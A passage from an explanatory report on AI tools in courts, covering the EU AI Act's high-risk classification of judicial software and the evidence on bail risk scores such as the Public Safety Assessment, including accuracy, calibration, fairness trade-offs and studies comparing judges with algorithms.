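Providers assess their own products against these conditions, which is a weakness because finding that one applies saves them a great deal of work. They must record their reasons before the product goes on sale and register it in the EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties. Regulators can ask for the assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a tool to avoid the rules. A court buying an exempt product should look it up in the database and ask the provider for its recorded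 reasons.

### Why profiling removes every exemption

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it also meets one of the four conditions. Whether a system profiles people usually depends on whether it evaluates them, for example by judging their reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age is not necessarily profiling, but using age to predict who will miss a court date is.

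The exemptions cover work that leaves the substance of the assessment to someone else. It makes sense to exclude profiling from them because a profile already contains a judgment about the person. Calling a reoffending score "preparatory" because a judge reads it later would hide the part of the process that matters most to the defendant.

This leaves little room for exemptions in law enforcement, where assessing a person's risk nearly always involves profiling. Providers may also not expect the rule to apply when the person profiled is a member of staff. The European Commission gives the example of software that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A tool that checks sentencing decisions for consistency could likewise lose its exemption if it profiles the judges.

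### Where the draft guidelines draw the line in court

Most of the European Commission's examples for courts come in pairs, in which a small change in the task changes the result.

| Work | Usually outside the category or exempt | Likely to be high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Hearings** | Transcribing a recording, or finding where someone discussed a topic | Summarising or selecting the key arguments |
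| **Legal research** | Searching rulings by keyword or area of law | Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of the case |
| **New claims** | Sorting them by type, such as contract or inheritance | Recommending whether a claim is admissible |
| **Allocation** | Assigning cases by judges' specialism and workload | Assessing whether the court has jurisdiction |
| **Rulings** | Correcting the style of a ruling that a judge has written | Drafting the ruling, even in a small claim |

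In its draft, the Commission places transcription tools outside the high-risk category because their purpose is to record what people said, not to analyse it. It applies this test strictly, even though it accepts that transcription errors may affect fundamental rights. A transcript that drops the word "not" from a witness's answer could change a verdict, so a court should still check its transcripts carefully.

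Summaries are harder to classify. The Commission would exempt a tool that produces neutral summaries of asylum interviews for the file, but it warns that a tool which summarises or selects the key arguments in court may be high-risk. Every summary leaves something out, and choosing what to omit requires a judgement about what matters. A provider that claims its summaries are neutral would need to show, using real hearings, that they do not regularly omit one side's points.

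Whether a legal research tool is exempt from the high-risk category depends on whether the search starts from the judge's query or from the case file. A judge who types "family maintenance" into a database still has to work out which of the listed cases are relevant. Software that analyses the file and selects the cases does some of that work for the judge. A search engine can be exempt even if it accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises published rulings. But judges could also paste the facts of a case into the search box, and a provider that advertises this use will find it hard to argue that its product is only a search engine.

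A recommendation on whether a new claim is admissible is high-risk, even if court staff review it afterwards, because a finding of inadmissibility can end the claim, whereas identifying the type of case only labels it. Purely technical admissibility checks are an exception. The Commission also gives no exemption to software that drafts small-claims decisions, or orders for payment where nobody disputes the debt, because the output is so close to the decision itself.

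### Draft guidance and later deadlines

The Commission published this guidance on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its original deadline of 2 February. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* attributes the delay partly to the need for more legal certainty. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but regulators are likely to start from them.

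The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June (European Parliament and Council, 2026), and the final regulation took effect on 27 July. Duties for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, including those for courts and police, now apply from 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

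If a provider first put a system on the market before December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The European Parliament and Council count from the first sale of a given type and model, so a police force could buy an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

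Lawmakers' two main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards weren't ready and that member states had been slow to set up their regulators. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had since published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. But the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan for another extension. Courts and police forces would be wise not to plan for one either, especially if they are about to sign a long contract.

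### Whether the category is too broad

Payment orders are the best example of why the high-risk category may cover too much. The debt is undisputed, the software fills in a template from structured data, and a judge can check the result in a few minutes. Yet the tool is in the same class as one that predicts whether a suspect will reoffend. The extra work this requires could persuade a court with a long backlog not to use the tool, which would also harm creditors, who would wait longer for their money. The Commission widens the category further by reading "and" as "or" in point 8(a), a reading that the CJEU could reject. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* credits the Commission with resisting pressure for a broad interpretation, but its example is household appliances, which does little to help courts.

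Advice can still settle a case as effectively as a decision. The bank in the SCHUFA case refused almost everyone with a low score, even though an employee formally decided. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found modest effects, so judges seem harder to sway. But a judge can see a risk score and override it, whereas a judge who receives three precedents has no way to object to the software's omission of a fourth. A draft ruling goes further, because it supplies the reasons along with the result.

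Timing is another reason to prefer the broad category. A provider has to classify its product before anyone uses it, when no figures exist on how often judges follow its advice. At that stage, the provider can know the tool's purpose but can mostly only guess at its influence. High-risk status means that someone has to test and document the tool, not that the tool is prohibited. A court ought to want that testing and documentation for any software that selects its precedents.

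On balance, the reply is convincing for tools that choose precedents or draft contested rulings, but much less so for undisputed payment orders. The Act lets the Commission add exemptions, and a narrow one for uncontested claims would be better than reading "preparatory" broadly enough to cover them.

### A court tool with three modules

Suppose a court buys a tool to help with thousands of claims over delayed flights. The first module extracts the facts of each claim, such as the length of the delay, and groups similar claims. The second searches earlier rulings for similar cases and identifies the judges' reasoning. The third uses the outcomes of those cases to suggest a decision and paragraphs for the ruling. A judge reads everything, edits it and signs. The European Commission discusses a tool with this design, though not for flight-delay claims.

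By itself, the first module performs a preparatory task, so its provider could exempt it after documenting the reasons and registering it. But if the module also flagged passengers who sue often as unreliable, it would be profiling them and could not be exempted.

The second module probably would not qualify even by itself. It starts from the facts of the claim and picks the precedents that fit them, whereas a tool that only searched by keyword for rulings on flight delays would be an ordinary search engine. The exemption for detecting patterns in past decisions, which the provider might invoke, requires a completed human assessment, and the judge hasn't started one.

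The third module is the clearest case. It recommends a result and writes part of the ruling, so it is neither procedural nor preparatory. It also does not improve a completed piece of work, because there is no ruling until the judge finishes editing.

Together, the three modules are one high-risk system, so the first loses its exemption. If it records a four-hour delay as two hours, the second module may look up the wrong precedents and the third may draft a refusal. The judge would then see a well-reasoned ruling based on the wrong delay, and would notice the error only by rereading the claim. If the court connects the modules for this purpose, the system is high-risk even when they come from three different suppliers and a judge signs the ruling.

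The court could still use the first module separately, for example to help clerks group incoming files, as long as its output doesn't go into the suggestions for judges. It could also add a plain keyword search without changing the result. To keep the suggested rulings, the court has to accept the high-risk duties. If the provider first sells the complete tool before 2 December 2027 and leaves the design essentially unchanged, the provider and the court have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If the tool reaches the market later, the duties apply from the first day.

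## Testing whether the predictions are good enough

High-risk status means that someone has to test a tool, but it doesn't specify how good the results must be before a court gives the tool more authority. Bail scores are the best place to examine this because American courts use them in hundreds of thousands of cases a year, and researchers can check what happened to the defendants judges released.

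### How nine facts become a bail score

The Public Safety Assessment, which scored the man arrested for assault in Kentucky, is a table of points. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide. It produces separate scores for missing a court hearing, for a new arrest and for a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the points:

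| Factor | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
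| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed hearing longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| **Maximum** | **7** | **13** | **7** |

The software then converts the points for missed hearings and new arrests to scales from 1 to 6. For new arrests, 0 points gives a score of 1, 1 or 2 points gives a 2, 3 or 4 points gives a 3, and so on up to 9 or more points, which gives a 6. For violent arrests, the software gives only a yes or no, setting a "violence flag" at 4 points or more.

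Suppose the Kentucky defendant is 22, has a theft charge pending and missed one hearing last year. A clerical error has also put another man's misdemeanour conviction in his file. He gets 7 points for new arrest, which convert to a score of 5, and 4 points for violent arrest, which is enough to raise the flag. Without the error he would have 6 and 3 points, so his new-arrest score would be 4 and he would not be flagged. The error therefore makes him look like a violent risk even if the other man's offence involved no violence.

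Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) sets strict rules for collecting the facts. Staff may use only adult court and criminal records, not anything the defendant says in an interview. They must not complete the assessment while the state or national database is down. If they cannot tell whether an out-of-state conviction was violent, they do not count it as violent. Two violent convictions from the same incident count as two, and a missed hearing still counts even if the court later dismisses the case.

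The scores predict entries in police and court records. A new arrest includes a citation or summons, whether or not a conviction follows. A failure to appear means that the defendant missed a hearing and the court issued a warrant or took a similar step, so the records may not distinguish a defendant who fled the state from one who mixed up the date.

An innocent person and a guilty one with the same record and charge get the same scores, so the scores do not measure guilt. They also measure dangerousness poorly. The new-arrest score counts a later arrest for shoplifting the same as one for robbery, and even the violence flag predicts an arrest, not an injury. A pending charge, which is still unproven, adds more to the new-arrest score than any other item.

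### Ranking people and estimating their risk

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS, found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. For a tool that predicts rearrest, an AUC of 0.70 means that seven times in ten, a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who was not, compared with five times in ten by chance.

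Results for sentencing tools vary more. A review of nine tools found values from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range narrowed to between 0.57 and 0.75, so small samples probably explain some of the extremes. An older analysis of 68 studies found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. These tools clearly have some predictive power, but they rank many pairs of people in the wrong order.

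Researchers prefer the AUC to simple accuracy because a useless tool can still score high on accuracy. If only 5 in 100 defendants commit a violent offence, a tool that always predicts that none will is right 95 per cent of the time.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the probabilities are right. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10 per cent of the people it gives a 10 per cent chance of rearrest are rearrested. Suppose a faulty tool halves everyone's true probability. The AUC stays the same, but a court that detains people above 35 per cent would now release people whose real chance is nearly 70 per cent. Calibration isn't enough either, since a tool that gives every defendant the average rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate high-risk defendants from low-risk ones.

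Calibration becomes more important as a tool gains authority, because an automatic cut-off leaves no judge to discount a number that seems wrong. Yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that very few validation studies report calibration. A tool that is well calibrated in one county may also be poorly calibrated in the next. Where police make fewer arrests for minor offences, they will rearrest fewer people at every score, even if defendants behave the same way. The Public Safety Assessment gives a level from 1 to 6 instead of a percentage, so a court that wants to know what a 5 means locally has to tally the outcomes of its own released defendants with that score.

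Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, because many crimes never reach the police and the number that do depends partly on how many officers are looking. A tool could be well calibrated for rearrest and still misjudge how much crime people commit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies of missed hearings, which courts record themselves.

### One thousand defendants

Suppose a court handles 1,000 defendants, and police would rearrest 200 of them if the court released everyone. A threshold flags 60 per cent of those 200 and 25 per cent of the other 800. Of the 320 people flagged, 120 are flagged correctly and 200 are false positives. The threshold misses the remaining 80 people whom police would rearrest.

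The figures are invented, but they don't make the flag look worse than real pretrial tools. Treated as a score with only two levels, it has an AUC of 0.675, near the middle of the range for those tools. Most of its flags are wrong because four times as many people would stay out of trouble as would not, so even a modest error rate in the larger group produces many wrong flags.

If the court automatically detains everyone who is flagged, 320 people go to jail without first getting a hearing, and 200 of them would not have been rearrested. At 30 days each, those 200 spend a total of 6,000 days in jail. Detention prevents at most 120 people from being rearrested during that month.

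If the flag only informs a judge, the harm from its errors depends on whether the judge can tell the 200 false positives from the 120 defendants whom police would have rearrested. A judge who releases half of the flagged defendants at random frees about 100 of the false positives and 60 of the others, which leaves the same proportion of errors among those still in jail. Another judge might learn enough at the hearing to free 140 of the false positives and only 30 of the others, leaving 150 people detained, of whom police would have rearrested 90. A judge who follows every flag produces the same result as the automatic system. Evidence about how people use the scores is needed to determine which of these judges a court has.

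Two hundred wrong flags are alarming, but a case against automation must also count the errors the judge would make without the tool, because the judge may do worse. If the same judge, working unaided, would jail 320 people, only 90 of whom police would have rearrested, automatic detention would prevent more rearrests and jail fewer people needlessly.

### What a threshold costs

The court could also move the threshold. These figures show plausible results for the same 1,000 people:

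| Threshold | People flagged | Correct flags | False positives | Missed rearrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 150 | 70 | 80 | 130 |
| **Middle** | 320 | 120 | 200 | 80 |
| **Low** | 520 | 160 | 360 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle correctly flags 50 more people whom police would rearrest and wrongly flags 120 more, or 2.4 wrong flags for each correct one. Lowering it again, from middle to low, adds four wrong flags for each correct one. If a flag means detention, the middle threshold therefore makes sense only to someone who would accept 2.4 needless detentions to prevent one rearrest, but would not accept four needless detentions to do so.

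Choosing among these rates is a value judgement, even for a court that treats both errors as equally serious. The middle threshold produces 280 errors, while releasing everybody produces only 200, so a court that gave the errors equal weight would not use any of these thresholds to detain people. A court that does detain on the flag has decided that a missed rearrest is worse than a needless detention. It should say so, and it may well want to weigh the errors differently for violent offences than for shoplifting.

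The developers of the Public Safety Assessment leave this choice to local officials. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the tool does not recommend release or detention. Each jurisdiction writes a matrix that matches scores to conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) obliges courts to report the three scores separately and to show the defendant's result on every factor. Anyone writing an automatic rule would have to decide how a high risk of missing court compares with a low risk of violence. Validating the scores does not validate that rule, so a court that wants to automate has to test the matrix too.

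### Why a score cannot be fair in every sense

The best-known argument about risk scores began in 2016, when reporters at ProPublica examined COMPAS. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled black defendants high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both findings can be true of the same tool because the two sides defined fairness differently.

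Comparing the 1,000 defendants with a second group of 1,000 helps to show why. In the second group, police would rearrest 400 people instead of 200. If the error rates are the same, the threshold correctly flags 240 people in this group and wrongly flags 150. A flag is therefore right 62 per cent of the time in the second group but only 37.5 per cent in the first, so a judge who treats a flag as equally reliable in both groups will overestimate the risk of flagged people in the first.

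The court could make flags correct equally often in both groups, but only by making the error rates unequal. It would have to flag 400 of the 600 people in the second group who would stay out of trouble to bring that group's flags down to 37.5 per cent correct while still finding 240 of the 400 who would not. Those 600 people would have a 67 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 25 per cent for people in the first group who would stay out of trouble.

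The general relationship is

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t$$

where $p$ is the group's rearrest rate, $v$ the share of flags that are correct, $t$ the share of future rearrests that the threshold finds, and $f$ the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. If two groups have different values of $p$ and the same $v$ and $t$, they must have different values of $f$. The only ways out are equal rearrest rates or a threshold that makes no false positives at all. Better software can reduce the errors, but no realistic amount of improvement removes the conflict.

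A tool has predictive parity if the same share of its flags is correct in each group, and equalised odds if its error rates are the same in each group. Which matters more depends partly on the tool's authority. A judge who reads a score as advice needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant, which favours predictive parity. If a score triggers detention automatically, it matters more whether people who would have stayed out of trouble are likelier to be jailed because of their group, which only the error rates measure. A court that makes an advisory tool automatic therefore can't rely on the old fairness test alone.

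Most published tests are of the first kind. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research states that the Public Safety Assessment predicts well across all racial and ethnic groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that validity was generally similar across groups in 11 studies of pretrial tools, but three studies found it lower for defendants of colour. They add that tests of equalised odds might have given a different result.

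Removing race from the inputs does not solve the problem. In American criminal data, black defendants tend to be younger than white ones, so a tool that adds points for youth adds them to black defendants more often. Leaving out gender can hurt women, because a tool that treats them like men may overestimate their risk. Rearrest rates also depend partly on policing. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a tool that predicts those arrests correctly will give them higher risk scores.

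### What the data leave out about judges

A court deciding whether a tool should replace a judge's predictions needs to know how good those predictions are. Two gaps in the records make the judge's predictions much harder to test than the tool's.

The first is that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Jailed defendants might have behaved differently from released ones with the same record. Suppose a judge jails young men who belong to gangs, and the database doesn't record gang membership. The released men are then safer than the jailed men, even though their files look identical. A simulation that releases the jailed men and assumes they would behave like the released ones will predict too few crimes and make the algorithm look better than it is.

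Missing details of this kind are common. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, examined the judges' written justifications in cases that looked alike in the data but ended differently. Some outcomes depended on how badly the victim was hurt, which the structured records did not include. In another case, the judge granted a personal bond knowing that the defendant had been in custody elsewhere. Other discrepancies were errors on forms. Some apparent inconsistency in judges' decisions therefore comes from gaps in the researchers' data.

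Testing is also difficult because judges have aims besides predicting risk. A judge who imprisons a low-risk offender for a grave crime may have predicted the risk correctly but wanted to punish or deter. Comparing such sentences with a risk score would count a disagreement about punishment as a prediction error. Bail decisions are a better test because the law usually gives judges fewer aims, though even there one judge may care most about violence and another about missed hearings.

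Laboratory studies avoid both problems by asking people only for predictions. In an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 400 online participants each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed who would reoffend within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that they were right 62 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS, but questions the comparison. Unlike judges, the participants learned after each guess whether they were right, and studies without that feedback found people considerably less accurate. The descriptions also summarised the relevant facts, which a judge has to find among police reports, arguments and a defendant's manner. The small gap reflects poorly on COMPAS, but the experiment is weak evidence of how well judges predict at bail hearings.

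### Judges against algorithms in New York

In the most influential comparison with real judges, the machine did better. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City. Judges may have aims other than reducing the risk the model predicts. To limit this problem, the researchers chose decisions in which the law directed judges to a narrow set of pretrial risks, and checked whether the results held if judges also cared about violent crime or racial inequality.

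To deal with the selective labels problem, the researchers relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges were much more lenient than others, although their defendants were similar on average. The researchers could start with the people whom lenient judges released and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate. They could then compare the crime committed by the rest with the crime committed by people the stricter judge released. They didn't have to guess what any of these defendants would do if released, because all of them had been. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions about what would have happened.

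In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. In another, it cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, and a city could not achieve both reductions in full. Still, the gains are large, and the algorithm could achieve them while reducing racial disparities.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a pattern in the judges' mistakes. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with 48 per cent. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight, releasing high-risk people charged with something minor and treating low-risk people harshly when the charge was serious. The best argument for automation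 is that judges are inconsistent. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, two members of the research team, argue elsewhere that judges treat similar defendants very differently, and that even the same judge varies from day to day.

However, the calculation pooled the judges, which assumed that they shared the same priorities and had equally useful private information. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out a test for errors that needs weaker assumptions. The test checks each judge separately for rankings of defendants that no reasonable set of priorities could explain. Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants and detains another of the same race. If the released group misses court more often than even the most pessimistic estimate for the detained group, the judge has ranked the groups wrongly. The test still needs an assumption about which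 characteristics a judge may care about for their own sake, because if every characteristic might count, any pattern of decisions could be deliberate.

An earlier version of the paper, Rambachan (2022), applied the test to New York decisions from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes about who would miss court. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, whose risks the judges treated as more alike than they were. Automating only the decisions about these defendants never made the results worse, and improved them by up to 20 per cent on a worst-case measure combining missed hearings with detention. Replacing the judges completely could make that measure up to 25 per cent worse, depending on the weight given to missed hearings and to detention. The data therefore support automating some decisions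 much more strongly than automating all of them.

### The experiment in Dane County

An experiment in Wisconsin had a less encouraging result for the tool that courts actually use, the Public Safety Assessment. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied 1,891 first bail hearings in Dane County, where it was decided at random whether the judge received the assessment and its recommendation. They compared the judge's decisions with automatically following the recommendation in every case. No court had done that, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have had.

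In hearings without the tool, the judge required cash bail in 25 per cent of cases, while the tool's formula would have required it in 36.5 per cent. Deciding by formula alone would have produced substantially more false positives, meaning cash bail for people who would have returned to court or stayed out of trouble without it. The increase was particularly large for non-white defendants. The formula did not clearly reduce the number of false negatives.

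The comparison also depends on how bad each error is. For missed hearings, the judge did better if a needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed case. For violent arrests, the judge did better from a ratio of 0.35 upwards. Below those ratios neither was clearly better, and the formula was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried. Many people would think a needless cash bail much less than a third as bad as a violent crime, and for them the experiment does not settle whether the judge or the formula decides better.

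The result is limited because it uses interim data from about 40 per cent of the experiment's cases. It also concerns cash bail, which some defendants pay to get out of jail, so a false positive did not always mean that someone stayed there. In addition, a local formula turned the three scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release. Some of the recommendation's harshness may come from Dane County's cut-offs, and a more lenient formula using the same scores might have done better.

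The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model now several generations old, and it too was harsher than the judge. Current models may do better, but no model can recover the details of a hearing from a dozen recorded facts.

Judges are not always more lenient than risk tools. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) estimated that judges in Virginia correctly released only 54.7 per cent of defendants for whom the state's risk tool recommended release. Dane County's result is evidence against letting the county's formula make its bail decisions, but it cannot show that judges everywhere outperform every algorithm. Similarly, New York's simulations cannot show that an older points table would match a model built for the city.

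### Which decisions a tool could take over

The findings from the New York and Dane County studies differ for the average case but are more similar at the extremes. Rambachan found that judges made their clearest mistakes with people at very low and very high risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, to avoid new arrests, a judge should follow the recommendation only when both numerical scores were relatively high and the violence flag was raised. Doing so improved the worst-case error rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

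The low-risk end is a better place to start automating. If a system automatically releases people with very low scores and sends everyone else to a judge, its mistakes will sometimes lead to a missed hearing or a new offence, but nobody goes to jail unless a judge has considered the case. Kentucky already does something similar with its release criteria for minor charges. Automatically detaining people with high scores has less evidence to support it and does more harm to those it wrongly detains.

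A court considering either step should test the exact rule it means to use on its own recent cases. Before seeing the results, it should decide how many needless detentions it would accept for each rearrest prevented. A good AUC from another state does not show whether the rule would meet that standard locally. The court should also compare the rule with its own judges, including how consistent they are, and report error rates for each group as well as overall.

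Automation also affects whether the court can keep testing the predictions. When a judge overrides some flags, the outcomes of the released defendants show how often the flags were wrong. If every flag leads to jail, there are no such outcomes, and the court can't tell from its records whether the tool's predictions have become badly wrong. The court could recover some of the evidence by releasing a few flagged people at random, but it would then have to explain to the others why they stayed in jail. Automatic release does not have this problem, because the court can see whether each person released comes back.

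## Measuring whether the human really decides

An agency that leaves the decision to a person still has to find out whether that person changes anything. The officer who confirmed 98 of 100 custody recommendations may have deferred to the software or may have agreed with it, and the log of confirmations looks the same either way.

Most case-management software can record how often an official agrees with the recommendation, how often the official overrides it, and how long the file stays open. The first two are a single measurement, since the agreement and override rates add up to 100 per cent. If the file was open too briefly to be read, the official can't have reviewed it carefully, but a longer time doesn't prove a careful review, since the official may have left the file open without reading it.

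The most important thing to measure is whether officials' overrides lead to fewer wrongful detentions or fewer crimes than following the tool would have. No log records this, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other decision.

### Agreement with advice the judge never saw

The Dane County experiment with the Public Safety Assessment also gives the best evidence of how much of judges' agreement with the tool comes from its influence. As Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the scores for all of them. In even-numbered cases, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them, while in odd-numbered cases the judge decided without it. In both groups the judge had a police officer's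 sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

In the 1,891 hearings that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5 per cent of the time when the judge could see it and 69.9 per cent when the judge couldn't. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 10 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the trial by saying that judges followed the tool 70 per cent of the time, but "followed" is the wrong word because the judge agreed almost as often without seeing the recommendation.

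The overall rate also combines two kinds of advice. When the tool recommended release on a signature, the judge agreed in 85 per cent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 89 per cent after seeing it. When it recommended cash bail, the judge agreed in 43 per cent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52 per cent after seeing it. Harsh advice may have had more influence than lenient advice, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

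*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results to the county. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest, the court commissioners who run these hearings released 45 per cent on a signature when they had the tool and 58 per cent when they didn't. Yet by the trial's measure, 28 per cent of defendants in the group with the tool committed a new offence, compared with 27 per cent in the other group. There was also no detectable difference between the groups in missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

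The researchers offer two tentative explanations. First, defendants with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores, so the scores gave the commissioners little information. Second, only about 5 per cent of defendants would have behaved differently under a signature bond than under cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect tool used by a perfect judge could hardly have changed the results. An agency therefore can't conclude that its officials ignored the advice just because outcomes didn't improve.

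Laboratory experiments also find that advice has a modest effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Participants who already agreed with the advice had no reason to change, so the share among those who disagreed must have been higher. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but clearly less accurately than the algorithm. The advice also affected predictions about high-risk black and white defendants differently. Participants in both experiments had no defendant in front of them and no career at stake, so the results are weak evidence about judges.

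### Judges who set the advice aside

A 2011 Kentucky law made the state's risk assessment mandatory and set a default of immediate release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It rose by four, from 63 to 67 per cent, and fell below its old level within a couple of years. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted release without money bail to more than 70 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants and others to almost none, so a statewide average is a poor guide to any one courtroom.

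Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a larger effect from the same reform. Judges already used the risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases before 2011. The reform mainly added a recommendation about what to do in low- and moderate-risk cases, but not in high-risk ones. Albright compared the two groups before and after the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. For cases near the cut-off, the recommendation alone increased decisions not to require money by 30 to 40 per cent.

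The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Albright measured whether the judge asked for money, while the four-point rise was in the share of defendants who got out of jail. Some defendants would pay bail if asked, so they go home either way. Albright's figure is also a relative increase from a low starting point. An auditor who wants to know whether a tool influences officials should look at their decisions before looking at the outcomes.

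Virginia added a risk tool to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s to help divert the lowest-risk quarter of non-violent offenders from jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The tool influenced sentencing, but judges followed fewer than half of its diversion recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

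Age is part of the explanation. Young offenders get high scores because they reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Full compliance with the tool would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but with judges free to override it, the increase was 4 points. Many of these overrides look like mistakes if measured only by reoffending, but a judge who is lenient because a 19-year-old seems less culpable is not making a prediction error. An agency therefore has to decide which aims its officials may lawfully pursue before it counts any override as wrong. With the same discretion, judges were also more likely to sentence a high-scoring defendant leniently if the defendant was white, which is harder to defend.

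### When an override helps

The court with 1,000 defendants shows why an override rate is a poor measure of quality. Its tool flags 320 people, 120 correctly and 200 wrongly. Suppose a judge overrides 30 per cent of the flags and releases 96 people. The result depends on how many of those 96 were wrongly flagged.

| How the judge chooses | False positives released | Correct flags released | People still detained | Share detained wrongly |
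|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At random** | 60 | 36 | 224 | 62.5% |
| **Well** | 80 | 16 | 224 | 54% |
| **Badly** | 48 | 48 | 224 | 68% |

Random overrides leave the share of wrong flags at 62.5 per cent, the same as with no overrides at all. If the judge releases a share $a$ of the false positives and a share $b$ of the correctly flagged people, the share of the remaining detentions that are wrong is

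$$w = \frac{200(1-a)}{200(1-a)+120(1-b)}$$

When $a$ equals $b$, the terms in brackets cancel and $w$ stays at 200/320. $w$ falls only when $a$ is larger than $b$, so the judge has to be better than chance at picking out the people the tool got wrong.

Random overrides free 60 people who would not have been rearrested, but the court could release the same total number of people with fewer rearrests by raising the threshold. Going by the results given earlier for the high and middle thresholds, a threshold that flagged 224 people would catch about 92 whom police would rearrest, along with 132 false positives. The random judge also detains 224 people, but only 84 of them would be rearrested, so about eight more people who will be rearrested go free. A fair test of a judge's overrides therefore compares the judge with the tool at the same release rate. Otherwise, the test cannot distinguish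 a judge who predicts badly from one who prefers to release more people.

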